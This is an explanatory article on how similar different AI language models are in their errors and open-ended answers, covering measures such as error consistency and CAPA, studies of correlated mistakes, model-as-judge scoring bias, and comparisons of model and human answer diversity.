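# Similarity among pre-trained AI models and the economic value of diversity

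## What it means for AI models to be alike

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and other companies train their own models, but they use overlapping collections of text and similar methods, so the models often give similar answers and make the same mistakes. This hardly matters to someone who wants one good answer, but it matters a good deal to a hospital that pays for a second model to check the first, and to job applicants when every employer in town screens them with models that misjudge the same people. Two models can be alike in origin without being alike in behaviour, or the reverse.

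### How developers build and run a model

In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to improve its predictions. For a language model, the examples are mostly text from the internet. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

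Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a wide range of information and patterns but can only continue text. If someone types in a question, the model may continue with an answer or with five more questions of the same sort.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of the answers they want, reward answers that human raters prefer, or reward solutions that pass a program's checks, as in mathematics and coding. This stage typically takes less computing power than pre-training but requires a lot of human labour.

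After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the developer can load them onto as many machines as it can afford. A running instance is the model working on one conversation or job. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish this "virtual instance" from the model itself (its architecture and weights) and from the hardware. Counting machines is a poor way to count instances, because servers in New York and Texas may process successive turns of one conversation, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

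### Degrees of relatedness

AI models are most alike when they are copies, meaning running instances of the same weights. Even copies can produce different words, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software draws one at random. Operators can also set copies up differently. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model, but treats the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and any attached database as parts of the surrounding system. A bank and a school can therefore run the same model and get rather different assistants, but a mistake that comes from the weights is likely to appear in both.

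Models can also be alike because developers tuned them from the same base model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) attributes this practice to the high cost of training a base model, which developers must spread over many uses. If a whole field builds on one or a few base models, their quirks can reappear in everything built on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how similar such models can be. It tested models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong option. Random choice among the wrong options would give one in three. For two related Llama models from Meta, one that handles only text and one that also handles images, the figure was 97%.

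Models that different developers train separately share no weights, but they may share much of their training text, architecture and training methods. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also make models more alike, even when they have different developers and base models.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) uses a finer scale, ranking pairs from most to least alike: a model and itself, two training runs that differ only in their random starting point, a base model and its instruction-tuned version, other models in the same family, and all remaining pairs. The researchers asked 21 open models which of two sentences was grammatical, and separately measured the probability each model assigned to the sentences. A model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities about as well as they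 matched those of a close relative, and the match differed significantly only for unrelated models. Shared origins therefore predict behaviour to some extent, and Kim and colleagues found the same for errors. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy, having the same developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and having the same architecture with about 8.

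But a model's origins are only a guide to how similar it is to other models, and outsiders often don't know them. On the 14,042 questions, one of Google's models (text-unicorn) and one from the company Writer (palmyra-x-v3) chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two, though an undisclosed link might explain the figure. Either way, a buyer who treated their answers as two independent opinions would have been badly misled. For practical purposes the two behaved as near-copies, meaning separately built models that succeed and fail on almost the same cases.

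### Four senses of "similar"

One can compare two models by their internal workings or by their outputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey both kinds of measure in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* and point out that two models can behave alike while their internal workings differ. Behaviour is what matters to users and anyone else affected by a model's decisions. Two models can behave similarly in four senses.

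Two models may give the same outputs, such as the same option on a test or nearly the same essay. They may make the same errors, failing on the same cases. They may have the same capability profile, meaning the same pattern of relative strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. Or they may have the same capability level, meaning they are about equally strong overall. Models with identical outputs are also alike in the other three ways, but being alike in any of those ways does not guarantee identical outputs. An invented example shows this with two models that each answer 100 questions on five tasks.

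| Task | Model A right | Model B right | Questions both got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90 | 60 | 4 |
| Reading images | 60 | 90 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 80 | 4 |
| Translation | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Law | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 390 | 390 | 32 |

Both models answer 78% of the questions correctly, so they have the same level but different profiles. A is much better at programming, and B is much better at reading images. A leaderboard that showed only the average would show a tie. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers often call models similar because they reach similar scores, and that a single number per model hides such differences.

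Both models score exactly 80 in mathematics, translation and law, but the overlap in their errors differs. In translation they miss the same 20 questions, while in law they have no errors in common. In mathematics they share four errors, the number expected by chance, because 20% of 20% is 4%. Errors are correlated when two models share them more often than their accuracies alone would predict, and in this table only the translation errors meet that definition.

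The correction for accuracy is needed because good models agree a great deal simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the case of two models that are each right 90% of the time and whose errors have nothing to do with each other: they will still agree on at least 81% of the questions. An older measure called error consistency, which they take as their starting point, subtracts this expected agreement:

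k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. The expected share, c_exp, is the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates. For two models that are each 80% accurate, it is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. In mathematics the observed share is also 0.68, so k is 0. In translation the observed share is 1, so k is 1. In law the models are both right on 60 questions and never both wrong, so the observed share is 0.60 and k is (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32, or −0.25, which means they overlap less than independent models would.

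Error consistency depends only on whether each model was right, so two models that mistranslate the same sentence in quite different ways count as agreeing. This matters in practice because a reader who sees two different translations has reason to suspect an error, but could take two identical wrong translations as confirmation.

AI models differ more in their overall performance than in their relative strengths across tasks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, using the 96 entries (each a model at a given reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks, or standard tests. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. However, when Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others, using three dimensions gave modestly better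 predictions than a single index with the linear models that predicted best. With methods that use decision trees, the single index did better.

Differences in level dominate partly because the models were released at different times. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Profile should therefore make up a larger share of the differences among models released around the same time, which are the ones a buyer usually chooses between.

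Some models also have recognisable profiles of strengths and weaknesses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates each model with a single number and finds that this predicts benchmark scores well, but it also cites an analysis by Burnham of nearly the same data that found a second dimension. Burnham named it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models, many of which at the time combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "jagged" to describe the capabilities of a system that excels at some hard tasks but fails at easier ones. Jaggedness does not necessarily make models different from one another, because they could all excel and fail at the same tasks.

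### Some economic terms

The value of a second model depends on which model its user already has. If v(A) is the value of having model A alone and v(A, B) is the value of having both, then the marginal value of B to someone who has A is v(A, B) − v(A). Suppose the user in the example above earns one point for every question that at least one model gets right, and can recognise the right answer on seeing it. Adding B to A is then worth 20 points in law, 16 in mathematics and nothing in translation, although B alone would be worth 80 in each.

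Two goods are substitutes when having one lowers the value of the other, and complements when having one raises it. A and B are substitutes even in law, where they never fail on the same task, because either one alone can do most of the tasks. A model that writes programs and one that finds faults in them are closer to complements, since the second is of little use to someone with no programs to check.

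Opportunity cost is what one gives up by using a resource one way instead of another. Suppose computing time is scarce and a model can answer 100 questions of any kind in an hour. If A spends the hour on programming, it gives 90 right answers and forgoes 60 about images, so it gives up two-thirds of a right image answer for each right programming answer. B gives up one and a half. A has the lower opportunity cost in programming, which is called a comparative advantage. A would keep that advantage over a stronger model that got 95 right on both tasks, because the stronger model would give up one image answer for each programming answer. Only the ratio between a model's scores on the two tasks matters, so comparative advantage depends on the model's profile and not on its level.

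An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the choice that caused it. An employer who picks a screening model will weigh its price and accuracy, but has little reason to consider the effect on an applicant whom the same model has already turned away everywhere else.

### Where the concern came from

Several lines of work brought the worry about sameness to AI at about the same time. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They described the history of the field as one of growing "homogenization". Machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share a network architecture, and foundation models let them share the model itself. By 2021 almost all the best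 language systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT, which Google also used in its search engine. Improvements and flaws in one of these models could carry over to every system adapted from it.

The term "monoculture" comes from farming and computer security, where a single pathogen or attack can ruin a uniform population. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, and prove that this can make their decisions worse on average even without an unexpected shock. The term now commonly also covers reliance on near-copies of the same algorithm.

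In 2020, people who forecast the course of advanced AI began to treat homogeneity as a separate variable from how fast AI develops or how many organisations build it. They mainly wanted to know whether the systems in use at a given time would all pursue the goals their makers intended, or all fail to. An early objection was that forecasters need to specify in what respect the systems are homogeneous, since systems can share algorithms and still differ in the data developers use to tune them.

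## How often different models make the same mistakes

How often two models give the same answer depends mostly on how accurate they are. On one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, the two models' accuracies and whether the same company made them explained 86.5% of the variation in how often pairs agreed overall. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and compared how often their answers matched with how often random picks would match.

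### Three sets of answers

Kim and colleagues used three datasets. The first comes from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and contains answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. The second comes from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, and covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which have ten options. For the third, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairs in all. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs by hand for comparison.

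| Leaderboard | Mean agreement when both models are wrong | Agreement from random picks | Model pairs above the random level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 0.60 | 0.33 | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 0.423 | 0.127 | 100% |

Many of the Hugging Face models are versions of Qwen, Llama or Gemma, because the researchers started from the 500 most accurate entries and kept up to five from each person who had tuned someone else's model. Shared origins explain little of the average, though. For two models of typical size and accuracy with different developers and architectures, the researchers' regression gives 0.398, still three times the random level.

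The résumés have no correct answers, so the researchers subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences across models. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. That overstates how much the models have in common, because both differences contain the same human rating. If the human rates an applicant too low, every model will seem to rate that applicant too high. Even if the human and the two models all made independent errors of equal size, the differences would correlate at 0.5, because half the variation in each would come from the human's errors.

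### Which pairs share the most errors

In the regression on the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 7 percentage points to how often two models agreed on their errors, and a shared architecture added 8. Models of similar size also agreed more. A shared developer added only about 2 points on Helm and about the same on the résumés, where the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

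On Helm, the models' accuracy mattered more than who developed them. The next table shows the agreement on errors that the coefficients imply for two models from different companies (and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures). "Strong" means one standard deviation above average accuracy, and "weak" means one below.

| Pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 0.74 | 0.45 |
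| Both average | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Both weak | 0.52 | 0.39 |

When two strong models on Helm are both wrong, they pick the same wrong option about three-quarters of the time, even though different companies made them. The pattern is weaker on Hugging Face. Two weak models there share slightly more errors than a strong and a weak one, which suggests that being at the same level matters about as much as being good. The 60,726 pairs also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 349 models and each model appears in 348 pairs.

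These regressions leave between 39% and 66% of the variation unexplained, depending on the dataset. The most striking case is the pair of near-copies from Google and Writer. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, differing on only about four.

### Using one model to mark another

Shared errors can make scores inaccurate when a developer has no answer key and grades models against another model's answers. Kim and colleagues tested this using the most accurate Helm model from each company as a judge. Each judge tended to score weaker models too high, especially those from its own company, and stronger models too low.

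For example, suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a weaker model is right on 60, including 5 that the judge gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 15. If their wrong answers matched a third of the time, the judge would mark 5 wrong answers as right and 5 right answers as wrong, so the model would still score 60. At Helm's average agreement of 60%, the judge marks 9 wrong answers as right and still marks 5 right answers as wrong, so the score rises to 64.

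A stronger model might be right on 90 questions, including 14 that the judge gets wrong. The judge would reject all 14 of those answers. Both models are wrong on only 6 questions, so even if their answers matched on all 6, the stronger model would score at most 82.

### A measure that uses the models' confidence

Counting matching answers ignores how sure each model was. A model that gives one option a probability of 51% and a model that gives it 99% count as agreeing, while a model at 49% and one at 51% may count as disagreeing. Goel and colleagues devised a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which uses the probabilities themselves. It keeps the formula for error consistency, (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), but calculates c_obs and c_exp differently.

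The observed agreement, c_obs, is now the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew an answer at random according to its own probabilities. To get it, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds the products for each question, and averages over the questions. The expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)m

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The last term, m, is the chance that two random picks among the wrong options match: 1 for a question with two options, a third for a question with four.

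Goel and colleagues work through an example with two questions, each with options A and B.

| Question | Right answer | Model 1: A, B | Model 2: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| 2 | B | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 |

On the first question the chance of agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and on the second it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so c_obs is 0.61. Each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.55, so c_exp is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore (0.61 − 0.505) / 0.495, or about 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, the maximum, because both models favour the right option on the first question and the wrong one on the second.

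CAPA also distinguishes between models that give the same wrong answer to a question and models that give different wrong answers. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right, miss the same 20, and are always certain of their answers. Their error consistency is 1 whichever wrong options they choose, but their CAPA is 1 if they always choose the same wrong option and 0.42 if they never do.

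Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to models from other developers in its group. On both question sets, similarity rose with accuracy, and more steeply among instruction-tuned models than among base models. This fits what Kim and colleagues found, but both studies used the same leaderboard, so only the Helm result counts as separate confirmation.

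### Hard questions and tempting options

Models could make the same mistakes just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 95% of the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones right, and their errors are independent within each half. Each model is 80% accurate overall, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 6.25%, and their error consistency is 0.14 rather than 0.

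Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained their trend. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found about the same similarity in every group, with a slight rise for the hardest. This is some evidence against difficulty as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out tempting wrong answers, because the formula assumes that a model that misses a question is equally likely to choose any wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own measure. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose them more often.

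When models get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On hard finance questions, *FinExam-10K* (2026) found that the most popular wrong option typically received 92% of the wrong answers, compared with about 60% if the picks had been random. According to the paper, this does not establish a shared cause inside the models.

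People choose some of the same wrong answers as models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared the wrong answers of models and human test-takers in reading comprehension. The wrong option people chose most often was also the one models chose most often on 53.9% of questions, compared with 34.9% expected by chance. Models' shared mistakes therefore probably come partly from how the questions are written, though models also learn from text by people who hold the same misconceptions.

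Some shared mistakes may also be errors in the answer key. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026), which is about tests for students, lists a wrongly marked key as one reason "wrong" answers cluster on one option. A faulty key could make accurate models look more alike than weak ones. If the key is wrong on 3 questions in 100 and good models all give the true answer to those, those 3 make up half the recorded errors of a model marked wrong on 6 questions, but only a tenth of the errors of a model marked wrong on 30.

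Two models that make the same mistake are a poor check on each other, whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the mistakes are caused by flaws in the questions, a model trained in a quite different way might make them too.

### Newer models and other kinds of task

The Helm data cover models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tieman and Markou (2026) report a more recent test in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They ran 38 models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, five times each on ten sets of questions, some of which ask for a number instead of offering options. For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer.

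The researchers' baseline accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. For each pair, they measured how often wrong answers to the same question coincided among the other 36 models. If nearly every model that misses a question picks option C, two models both picking C adds little to their similarity score. The researchers then rescaled the result so that 0 means chance and 1 means the most agreement possible. Typical pairs scored about 0.14. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and other models' wrong answers coincide 60% of the time. By chance, the pair would give the same wrong answer in about 7% of the cases where at least one errs. With a score of 0.14, they would do so in about 20% of those cases.

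Tempting answers therefore do not fully explain the shared mistakes, but differences in question difficulty still might. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so it treats all questions as equally hard. For example, if all the errors fell on a quarter of the questions, and each model independently missed 80% of those, the same calculation would give a score of 0.36.

Question difficulty is a weaker explanation for why some pairs of models share more errors than other pairs of similar accuracy. Tieman and Markou also had the models answer open-ended prompts, and used a file-compression program to measure how far the texts of two models followed the same patterns. Pairs with the most similar texts scored 0.167 for shared errors, and pairs with the least similar texts scored 0.086. A link remained after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The effects of a shared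 developer and architecture in Kim and colleagues' data are similar evidence. Some of the similarity in errors seems to come from the models themselves, though nobody has cleanly separated it from the effect of the questions.

Models also share errors when they judge which of two answers is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared leading proprietary models with open-weight ones on RewardBench, a test of such judgements. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between Google's own Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The leading models were also more accurate on this test, so the two groups may have found different cases hard. But on a second dataset, where most of that advantage disappeared, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges still shared more errors than the open-weight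 judges did, while the Gemini judges shared about as many as the open-weight ones. The experiment does not identify the cause.

Questions that ask for numerical estimates have no tempting answer options. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme quantities. A check of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly faulty, but removing them changed the models' average error by only about 5%. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' findings, models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than the rest. This suggests that the questions, or text that all the models had learned from, mattered more here than model family.

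A study of forecasts found an even higher number, but it deserves less weight. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. But a forecasting error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two forecasters gave every event a probability of roughly 50%, their errors would correlate almost perfectly, even if their small departures from 50% were unrelated. A fair comparison would need people and models to forecast the same events.

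Some evidence suggests that newer models also agree more on tasks with no wrong answer. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models to pick the most important sentences in 120 web documents. They compared the choices with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes, and subtracted the overlap expected from sentence position and length. As a share of the sentences chosen, the remaining overlap was 4% between two readers, about 6% between two models from 2024, and about 18% between two models from 2026. The newer models also tended to be more capable, and the researchers could not separate the effects of recency and scale.

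## How similar models' answers to open-ended questions are

Many requests, such as those for a slogan or a short story, have no single right answer, so researchers can't compare models by their errors. To tell whether a second model would offer anything new, they have to measure how similar the models' answers are. Two answers to the same question will be somewhat alike just because they share a topic.

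### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. They collected 26,070 of these questions from real conversations with a chatbot and picked 100 for testing. More than 70 models each answered every test question 50 times, and the main results cover 25 of those models.

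The researchers compared the answers by embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

When two different models answered the same question, their answers had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The 50 answers that a single model gave to a question were also similar, averaging above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs drawn from all the answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

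Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." In the study's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. When plotted, the answers formed two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

### What counts as a high score

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to different questions are too weak a baseline for judging how similar answers to the same question are. A metaphor about time and a blurb for an invented religion share neither topic nor format, so almost any two sensible answers to one question will be more alike than those two. The paper suggests a stricter baseline, made up of pairs of answers that respond to the same question with different ideas,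 such as time as a river and time as a thief.

They used two methods to look for such pairs among the original answers of 43 of the models. A clustering program grouped the answers by their embeddings, and Claude Fable 5 separately read the answers and labelled each one's main idea.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (clustering, 50 questions) | 0.72 | 32% |
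| Same question, different ideas (labels, 15 questions) | 0.70 | 20% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. But the stricter baseline does not explain all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same question scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the share for pairs with different ideas found by clustering, and 3.1 times the share for those found by labelling.

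The 61.2% comes from a test of how much each model repeats itself, so it is weak evidence about whether different models agree. Any group whose members sometimes have the same idea, including a group of people, would also show some excess. The ratio therefore shows that ideas recur, but not that they recur more often than among human writers.

For different models, the averages range from about the level of two different ideas (0.71) to about 0.1 above it (0.82). Another of Jiang and colleagues' results also suggests that models keep some individuality. They pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a question and took the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about 8 models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, and 1 if different models' answers didn't overlap at all.

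### One dominant idea and many rare ones

The time metaphors form one dominant group, rivers, rather than two. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each of 2,150 original answers compared time to, and 90.2% mentioned a river. A thief came second at 4.5%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%. The researchers then collected 750 new answers from 15 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The river appeared in 80.5% of these, followed by a long tail of rarer comparisons. Among the 617 new answers that gave one metaphor rather than a list, 85.1% used the river.

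Correcting the description does not make the models look more varied, because one idea with 85% of the answers is more concentrated than two ideas with half each. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried, so the example exaggerates the general pattern.

People might favour the river just as much as models do, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to on a small scale, but did not use the answers they received because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

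### Similar content, different presentation

An embedding reduces a text to one vector, so readers can't tell from a similarity score whether two answers share ideas, vocabulary or layout. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 separate measures instead. They took 279 questions from Jiang and colleagues' Infinity-Chat collection, removed any instructions about style or format, and put the questions to 18 models. They analysed 30 answers per model to each question.

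For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers from the same model, two answers from different models, and two answers drawn at random from all questions and models. They then combined the three:

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

N measures how close different models' answers are, from 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs of answers to 1 if they are as close as answers from one model. The distance between embeddings is 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 for answers from different models, and 0.101 for answers from one model, so N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91.

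| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Best match for each sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Words shared in the same order | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The models' answers mostly had similar content but different wording. Their grammar and emotional tone were also similar, but they differed in variety of vocabulary, formatting, and whether they opened or closed with a stock phrase such as an offer of more help.

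The N of 0.905 for embeddings needs the same caution as Jiang and colleagues' scores, because nearly all the random pairs answer different questions, which makes D_random large and pushes N towards 1. By raw distance, answers from two models are 74% further apart than two answers from one model. Qiu and colleagues use N only to rank the measures. By any of the measures in the table, a user who wants a different answer will on average get more variety from asking a second model than from asking the first one again.

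The researchers also checked the measures against human judgement. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair, first for overall similarity and a day later for meaning and form separately. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Using the same embedding model to match the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.61. For form, the correlation was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

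Two answers can have a high embedding similarity even when raters don't find them very similar. In one pair, two models explained what a linear graph is in mathematics, and their answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85. One gave a correct definition, an example and a list of applications. The other gave a short definition and an example that contradicted it. The raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall.

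### Comparisons with people

Some studies give people and models the same task, so the shared question affects both groups equally. Wenger and Kenett (*We're Different, We're the Same*, 2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main comparison used seven models from seven developers. The figures below are average distances between two respondents' answers (1 minus embedding similarity), so higher numbers mean more variety.

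| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of words, each prompted by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On average, a single model's answers were about as original as a single person's, but the models' answers were much more like each other than people's were. Part of this gap in similarity on the first test may come from how the answers were written, because it shrank from 0.28 to 0.14 when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses. Five of Meta's Llama models varied about as much as the seven unrelated models, so having the same developer made little difference.

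Models also write similar stories, as judged by human raters as well as by embeddings. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), D K and Hatzel took 44 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, each with two short stories by different people. Ten models wrote two stories for each prompt. Human raters then read a reference story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the reference was by one model and the options were by another model and a person, raters chose the model's story 91% of the time.

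The researchers then judged 53,240 such comparisons with an automatic method that agreed with the human raters 82% of the time. When one human story was the reference, the second human story beat a model's story only 30.8% of the time. For most models, the model's own second story won 80% to 90% of comparisons.

So a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. This makes sense if models write near the middle of the human range, just as the centre of a town is closer to most houses than a randomly chosen house is. But these human stories may be more varied than usual, because D K and Hatzel used only those with at least 100 upvotes, and readers may upvote unusual ideas.

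One-word answers are simpler to compare because differences in phrasing can't be mistaken for differences in content. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 105 models gave one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses.

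For 20 of the categories, Parikh had older data on the first example that came to people's minds. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. When naming a tree, only 31% of people named an oak. People were more uniform than the models when naming a country, since 66% named their own, the United States, which the models hardly ever named.

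Each model answered several times while each person counted once, so Parikh also compared the groups with one vote per model in 14 categories. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people, meaning that the models' votes were as spread out as if they had been split equally among 2.2 answers. The people, American undergraduates from around 2004, listed as many examples as they could instead of giving one. A broader group would probably have varied more.

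Models' answers also vary less than people's when the question calls for judgement. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people about quantities in legal situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About half the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal amount. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's but less varied, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

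### Asking for something different

Asking for more variety can make models' answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, such as telling the model to avoid clichés or to work out what most models would write and then do something else. All five usually increased the spread of the embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%.

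It is less clear that the models had more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that Claude could not assign to any idea also roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The study did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

The other studies found smaller gains. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as original and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. This raised the average distance between models on the object test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the stories that models in its group had already written for a prompt and told it to write something as different as possible. The new stories were still much more like each other than like human stories.

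One reason may be that models also agree on what counts as unusual. When Parikh asked 44 models for a "fruit", they named 4 different ones. When asked for an unusual fruit, they named 12, but durian and rambutan together made up 78% of those answers. A user who asks for something unusual may get a less common answer, but other users who ask will often get the same one.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

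Whether models' answers are becoming more or less similar over time depends on what researchers measure. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared three years of model releases on Infinity-Chat questions and the object test, and found that embedding similarity had risen. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models, using one release from each family in 2024, 2025 and 2026. They also found a rise in embedding similarity, but did not find one in most of their other measures.

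| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| Best match for each sentence | +9.6% |
| Words shared in the same order | +3.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock closing phrase | +169.0% |

The distance between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures where it changed significantly. Meanwhile, models became more repetitive, with the distance between answers from the same model falling on 17 of the 22 measures where it changed significantly.

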